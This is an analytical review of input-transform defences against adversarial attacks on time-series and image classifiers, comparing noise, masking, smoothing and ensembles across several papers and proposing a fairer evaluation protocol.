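The results so far come from different networks, datasets and attacks, so they can't show whether masking, for example, is a better defence than noise. Han tested all five transforms on the same 128 time series datasets with the same network, InceptionTime, but compared the single transforms only by clean accuracy, a related score (F1) and training time. The paper reports robust accuracy only for defences that combine the transforms.

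### Five transforms at five strengths

The table lists the transforms from highest to lowest clean accuracy. "Typical change" is the root-mean-square difference between a series and its transformed copy, for series scaled to zero mean and unit variance, as many in the UCR archive are.

| Transform | Setting | Typical change | Clean accuracy | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 82.3% | – |
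| Kernel smoothing | 10 weights, s = 5 | depends on the series | 81.3% | 13% |
| Pointwise masking | half of the points | 0.71 | 77.9% | 6% |
| Jitter | up to ±1 on three quarters of the points | 0.50 | 77.3% | 7% |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.3 | 0.30 | 75.9% | 7% |
| Segment masking | up to a quarter of the series | up to 0.50 | 75.2% | 14% |

The table ranks particular settings rather than kinds of transform, because the settings differ so much in strength. Masking a tenth of the points instead of half would probably reduce accuracy less, and using noise with σ = 1 would reduce it more.

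Gaussian noise makes the smallest typical change of the four random transforms but lowers accuracy more than jitter or pointwise masking, so strength doesn't fully explain the order. Jitter and pointwise masking may lower accuracy less because they leave some points unchanged, and a trained network can learn to rely on those.

Smoothing is hard to place on the same scale. With these settings, it is close to a simple ten-point moving average. A wave that repeats every 100 points loses about 1% of its height, while one that repeats every 20 points loses about a third. The small loss of accuracy therefore suggests that the classes in most of these datasets differ mainly in slow changes.

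### The combined defences under attack

Han attacked the two combined defences: the network that picks a transform (or none) at random on each pass, and the average of six separately trained networks. Han compared them with adversarial training and defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first.

Every attack could change each point by up to 0.1. Besides FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, Han used GM, which produces smooth perturbations, and SWAP, which tries to push the second most likely class just ahead of the first. These are the accuracies for InceptionTime:

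| Attack | No defence | Random pick | Distillation | Adversarial training | Six-network average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 62.1% | 80.8% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| FGSM | 48.6% | 58.9% | 48.0% | 57.9% | 62.9% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 53.9% | 48.3% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 54.3% | 45.7% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| GM | 47.8% | 54.2% | 57.9% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| SWAP | 46.3% | 57.3% | 58.0% | 50.9% | 58.1% |
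| Carlini–Wagner | 44.6% | 53.2% | 57.1% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Training time, relative to no defence | 1 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 22 | 6.5 |

Han concludes that the six-network average defends better than adversarial training in most cases, at 29% of the training time. The saving in time is clear. On a second network, ResNet18, the average took only 16% of the time and scored 66.8% under PGD, compared with 64.3% for adversarial training and 49.5% for no defence. (The ResNet18 tests covered only a subset of the datasets.)

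The difference in robustness is less certain. BIM and PGD used the same step size of 0.0005, and the attacks started within 0.001 of the original series, so they are almost the same attack. Yet the adversarially trained InceptionTime scored 57.7% under one and 53.8% under the other. That 3.9-point gap is larger than the six-network average's 2.1-point lead over adversarial training under PGD. Under BIM, adversarial training leads by 3.4 points.

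The lead under PGD also comes entirely from clean accuracy. On InceptionTime, both defences kept 67% of their clean accuracy under PGD. On ResNet18, the average kept 78% and adversarial training kept 80%. Higher clean accuracy is still useful to a defender, but these figures are no evidence that the transforms make an attack harder than adversarial training does.

The distillation results suggest that some of the attacks were weak. Han acknowledges that earlier work has defeated distillation, and Carlini and Wagner did so in 2017 with the attack named in the table. In this comparison, distillation keeps 57.1% accuracy under that attack, almost the same as the six-network average. If the attack can't break a defence it is known to break, accuracy under it is poor evidence that any other defence works.

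The random pick is the worst choice for most users. On InceptionTime, it gained 10.6 points under PGD but lost 20.2 points on clean inputs, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about two thirds of inputs are adversarial. On ResNet18, it scored 48.1% under PGD, slightly below the undefended network.

The strength of the PGD test depends on how the attacker computed the gradients. Han's theorem assumes that each gradient comes from an earlier random draw. If the attack computed gradients through the transforms, with a new draw at each of its 1,000 steps, it would have done much of the averaging that EOT does, as Gao and colleagues found for other random defences. But Han reports no EOT attack and does not specify whether the attack on the six-network average used gradients from all six networks. An attack that used only some of them would do less damage than one that used them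 all.

### Noise against smoothing

The missing robust accuracies for single transforms are available for two of the five transforms. In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of network on the same 128 datasets, with white noise, a Gaussian smoothing filter or neither in front of the network. Their attacks computed gradients through this defence layer. The table shows the share of adversarial series that the networks misclassified under PGD and under FFT, the most successful of their attacks, which adds a penalty that pushes the perturbation towards high frequencies.

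| Network | PGD: no defence | PGD: noise | PGD: smoothing | FFT: no defence | FFT: noise | FFT: smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 64.8% | 54.0% | 56.8% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 69.8% |
| LSTM-FCN | 63.9% | 51.2% | 59.9% | 72.9% | 64.5% | 71.7% |
| MACNN | 51.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 48.6% |
| ResNet18 | 86.9% | 65.9% | 73.7% | 90.8% | 76.3% | 81.0% |
| TS2V | 50.8% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 65.3% | 54.2% | 52.4% |

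Both transforms slightly reduced the success of every attack on every network. Noise did better on three networks and smoothing on two. Averaged over the five, the difference between them was about two points under PGD and one under FFT.

Noise and smoothing differ more in how much the attacker had to change the series. In all 25 combinations of network and attack, successful perturbations were larger with noise than with no defence. For InceptionTime under PGD, the average ℓ2 length rose from 1.33 to 1.98 with noise. With smoothing, it fell slightly to 1.28 for InceptionTime and from 1.37 to 1.06 for LSTM-FCN. An attacker who knew about the smoothing filter sometimes needed a smaller perturbation than without it.

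The FFT attack did slightly better than the same attack without the frequency penalty on four of the five smoothed networks, even though smoothing removes high frequencies and might be expected to help most against FFT. Li and colleagues point to the fifth network, TS2V, where FFT did worse, but the difference is 0.1 points. An attack that passes through the filter can find high-frequency changes that survive it, or rely on lower-frequency ones.

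These results don't settle which transform is better either, because Li and colleagues do not give the noise level or the filter width. They report that networks using smoothing were slightly more accurate on clean series than those using noise, so part of noise's advantage on three networks may be because it was applied more strongly.

### Masks added to a certified vote

Transforms are also harder to compare when they are combined, because each may help in a different way. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, added light masking to randomized smoothing. They trained one network on noisy series with a random 10% of the points blanked. To classify a series, they made 1,000 noisy copies, applied the same five masks to each, averaged the network's outputs over the five masked versions of each copy, and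 took a vote across the copies. The Gaussian noise provides the robustness guarantee, and the masks are meant to make the vote more decisive.

Suppose there are two classes, and the winner's lead in the network's score varies between noisy copies like a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The winner's share of the vote is then Φ(μ/s), and the certified radius becomes

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\Phi(\mu/s)\right) = \frac{\sigma\mu}{s}$$

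Reducing the score's variance without lowering its mean increases the radius. Averaging m outputs with correlation ζ multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m. With five outputs and ζ = 0.8, the variance falls by 16% and the radius grows by 9%.

Dong and colleagues also assume in their proof that masking weakens the network's response to noise but leaves its average output unchanged. For a linear classifier with no constant term, masking weakens the noise response and the average output equally. Five masks that each keep 90% of the points would make the radius about 1% smaller than with no masks. Any gain has to come from the network's nonlinearity or from training on masked series.

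They compared this method with a single smoothed network and with an ensemble of five smoothed networks trained from different random starting weights, without masks. These are the average certified radii for InceptionTime at σ = 0.4, with accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | One network, five pointwise masks | One network, five segment masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) | 0.540 (60.4%) |
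| SyntheticControl | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) | 0.776 (91.0%) |
| CBF | 0.979 (100%) | 0.981 (100%) | 0.978 (99.9%) | 0.979 (100%) |
| CricketX | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) | 0.874 (81.5%) |
| CricketY | 0.776 (83.6%) | 0.806 (82.8%) | 0.795 (80.5%) | 0.786 (80.5%) |
| CricketZ | 0.825 (83.1%) | 0.836 (84.6%) | 0.840 (83.8%) | 0.855 (83.8%) |

The masks more than doubled the certified radius on ChlorineConcentration, the dataset most vulnerable to attack, but reduced both radius and accuracy on SyntheticControl. On CBF there was almost no room for improvement, because the radius certified with 1,000 copies can be at most about 2.5σ, or 1.0. Training with masks took no longer than training one network, while training five networks took about five times as long.

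The average radius makes less accurate methods look better than they should. A wrong answer usually counts as a radius of zero, but these averages can't have been calculated that way. At σ = 1.6, the single network had an accuracy of 54.8% on ChlorineConcentration and an average radius of 3.23. No radius at that noise level can exceed about 4, so counting the errors as zero would give an average of at most 2.2.

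On SyntheticControl at σ = 0.8, segment masks raised the average radius from 1.25 to 1.43 but lowered accuracy from 100% to 79.3%. If the average covers only correct answers, counting errors as zero reduces 1.43 to 1.13, and the apparent gain becomes a loss.

The ensemble without masks separates the benefit of averaging from that of masking. On ChlorineConcentration, a PGD attack of ℓ2 length 0.5 succeeded 79% of the time against one smoothed network, 54% against five, and 47% against one network with five pointwise masks. Averaging five networks without masks therefore gave most of the improvement, though it took more training. On CricketX, the rates were 18%, 14% and 18%, so the masks did not help. Masks worked best when they hid few points. They usually reduced the accuracy of LSTM-FCN, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of sequential models to missing values.

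### Fifteen image transforms against one attack

*FENCEBOX* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) reports a wider comparison on images. The researchers applied 15 transforms to the inputs of an unmodified Inception-v3 and attacked 100 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The attacker had to make the network output a chosen wrong label, with a root-mean-square change to the image of at most 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy for six of the transforms. The unaware attack is PGD on the network without the transform, and the adaptive attack is BPDA, with the identity replacing the transform when gradients are computed.

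| Transform | Clean | Unaware PGD | Adaptive BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94% | 76% | 26% |
| Blanking small boxes | 94% | 1% | 6% |
| Random motion blur | 92% | 63% | 30% |
| Random glass blur | 83% | 70% | 4% |
| Random cropping and resizing | 98% | 72% | 75% |
| Random warping on a grid | 95% | 73% | 52% |

In this table, masking does not help, noise and blur help only against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and moving pixels around works best. Qiu and colleagues recommend a transform that moves pixels if a defender can use only one.

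The masking result is weak evidence about masking in general, because the transform blanks at most eight boxes of at most 8 × 8 pixels, under 0.6% of a 299 × 299 image. Han's pointwise masking blanked half of each series, and Levine and Feizi blanked 98% of each ImageNet photograph for their largest certificates.

The strength of the Gaussian noise is uncertain too. Qiu and colleagues give its standard deviation as 0.0005 to 0.005, at most a tenth of the attack's size. Those numbers may be variances, since the noise function in the library they used takes a variance. If so, the standard deviation was 0.02 to 0.07, a more plausible level for recovering 76% of the images.

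BPDA also favours transforms that move pixels, because it computes gradients as if the transform were the identity. This gives the exact gradient for each draw of added noise, but for a crop or a warp it assigns gradients to the wrong places in the image, which weakens the attack. Grid warping therefore appeared to do better than noise, but its accuracy fell to 9% when Qiu and colleagues attacked it with EOT instead, using 30 draws per step.

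Their measure of attack success can also be misleading, because it counts only images that receive the attacker's chosen label. Under BPDA, only 1% of the warped images received that label, but 48% received some wrong label. Accuracy is the more useful measure for a user who wants correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues' best combination, a form of JPEG compression with grid warping, kept 60% accuracy after 50 rounds of BPDA with EOT. When the attacker ignored the compression, used EOT on the warping alone and kept trying the results, accuracy after 50 rounds fell to 40%. This attack needed 7,424 rounds to reach 90% success, which they consider impractical. When the compression was applied three times, even 50% success took more than 10,000 rounds, but a better attack on the compression step might need far fewer.

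### Transforms or the ensemble?

Han's strongest defence is an ensemble. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the ensemble's contribution from that of the transforms in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*. They studied an earlier defence for MNIST digits that trains each network on images altered by one of 72 transforms, then combines the networks' outputs. Fourteen of the transforms, such as shifts and rotations, are reversible, so an attacker can compute a perturbation for the transformed image and map it back to the original. The other 58 include noise, blur, median filtering and compression.

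A majority vote of networks trained with the 14 reversible transforms was 99.7% accurate on clean digits. The first adaptive attack finds the network whose adversarial examples transfer best to the others, then attacks only that one. Using PGD with a pixel budget of 0.3, it cut the vote's accuracy to 16.7%. The second attack, which combines perturbations from every network it has not yet fooled, cut accuracy to 15.3%. Even examples made on an ordinary network outside the ensemble cut it to 33.2%. Training the networks with different transforms did not make them different enough to withstand the same perturbation.

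Liao and colleagues then used the PGD examples from that ordinary network to test ensembles built on irreversible transforms. Accuracy was around 50%, and increasing the number of networks from 14 to 56 changed it little. They conclude that the ensembles' robustness comes mainly from the irreversible transforms, not from having many networks.

That conclusion applies to a transferred attack. Liao and colleagues did not run their adaptive attacks on irreversible transforms because they could not carry the perturbation back to the original image. But an attacker can get gradients through noise, blur and compression without reversing them. The extra robustness might therefore disappear under an attack designed for those transforms, as happened with many other defences.

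### How to run a fair comparison

A fair comparison first requires transforms of equal strength. When Dziedzic and Krishnan matched distortion on images, noise and compression performed similarly. For a time series with unit variance, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 makes the same root-mean-square change as jitter of up to ±0.6 on three quarters of the points, or masking of 9% of the points. Han used much stronger jitter and masking. The tester has to choose the smoothing width separately for each dataset.

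It is better to base the final comparison on clean accuracy, because that is what the defender gives up in exchange for robustness. The tester would train networks with each transform at several strengths and plot their robust accuracy against their clean accuracy. The transform with the higher curve at a given clean accuracy is the better defence. The tester also needs to test each network with its transform switched off.

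The tester should run PGD through the transform with a new random draw at each step, and increase the number of EOT draws until accuracy stops falling. An attack on an ensemble should take gradients through the average of all its networks. The tester should check each attack with an unlimited budget and report accuracy over all inputs.

For time series, the comparison should also include attacks at different frequencies, because using only one kind could make smoothing look far better or worse than it is. Forestier, Pialla and colleagues designed an attack with smooth perturbations, which are harder for both people and a detection network to detect. A smoothing filter will leave much of such a perturbation in place. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) describes an attack that changes only high frequencies, and only in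 short stretches that distinguish the classes. It performs as well as earlier attacks while using perturbations about 17.4% smaller.

Transfer attacks need a separate test, which Han leaves to future work along with other black-box attacks. The attacker should build examples on an undefended network and on one trained with the same transform, and should apply the transforms while building them. Every defence can then be tested on the same adversarial series.

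Testers also need repeated training runs to confirm small differences. With 128 datasets, they can compare two defences on each dataset and average the differences. If those differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, close to the 2.1-point lead that Han's ensemble had over adversarial training under PGD.

Finally, an ensemble of transformed networks needs an ensemble of undefended ones as a control. Han proves that averaging reduces variance, so an ensemble should be more accurate than its average member. The six transformed networks would average 78.3% on clean series if tested separately, but they scored 83.9% together. The same proof applies to six undefended networks trained from different random starting weights, each of which would score about 82.3% alone. Training them would take about 7% less time than training Han's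 ensemble. If they did as well under the same attacks, the robustness would come from averaging six networks, and the transforms would be unnecessary.
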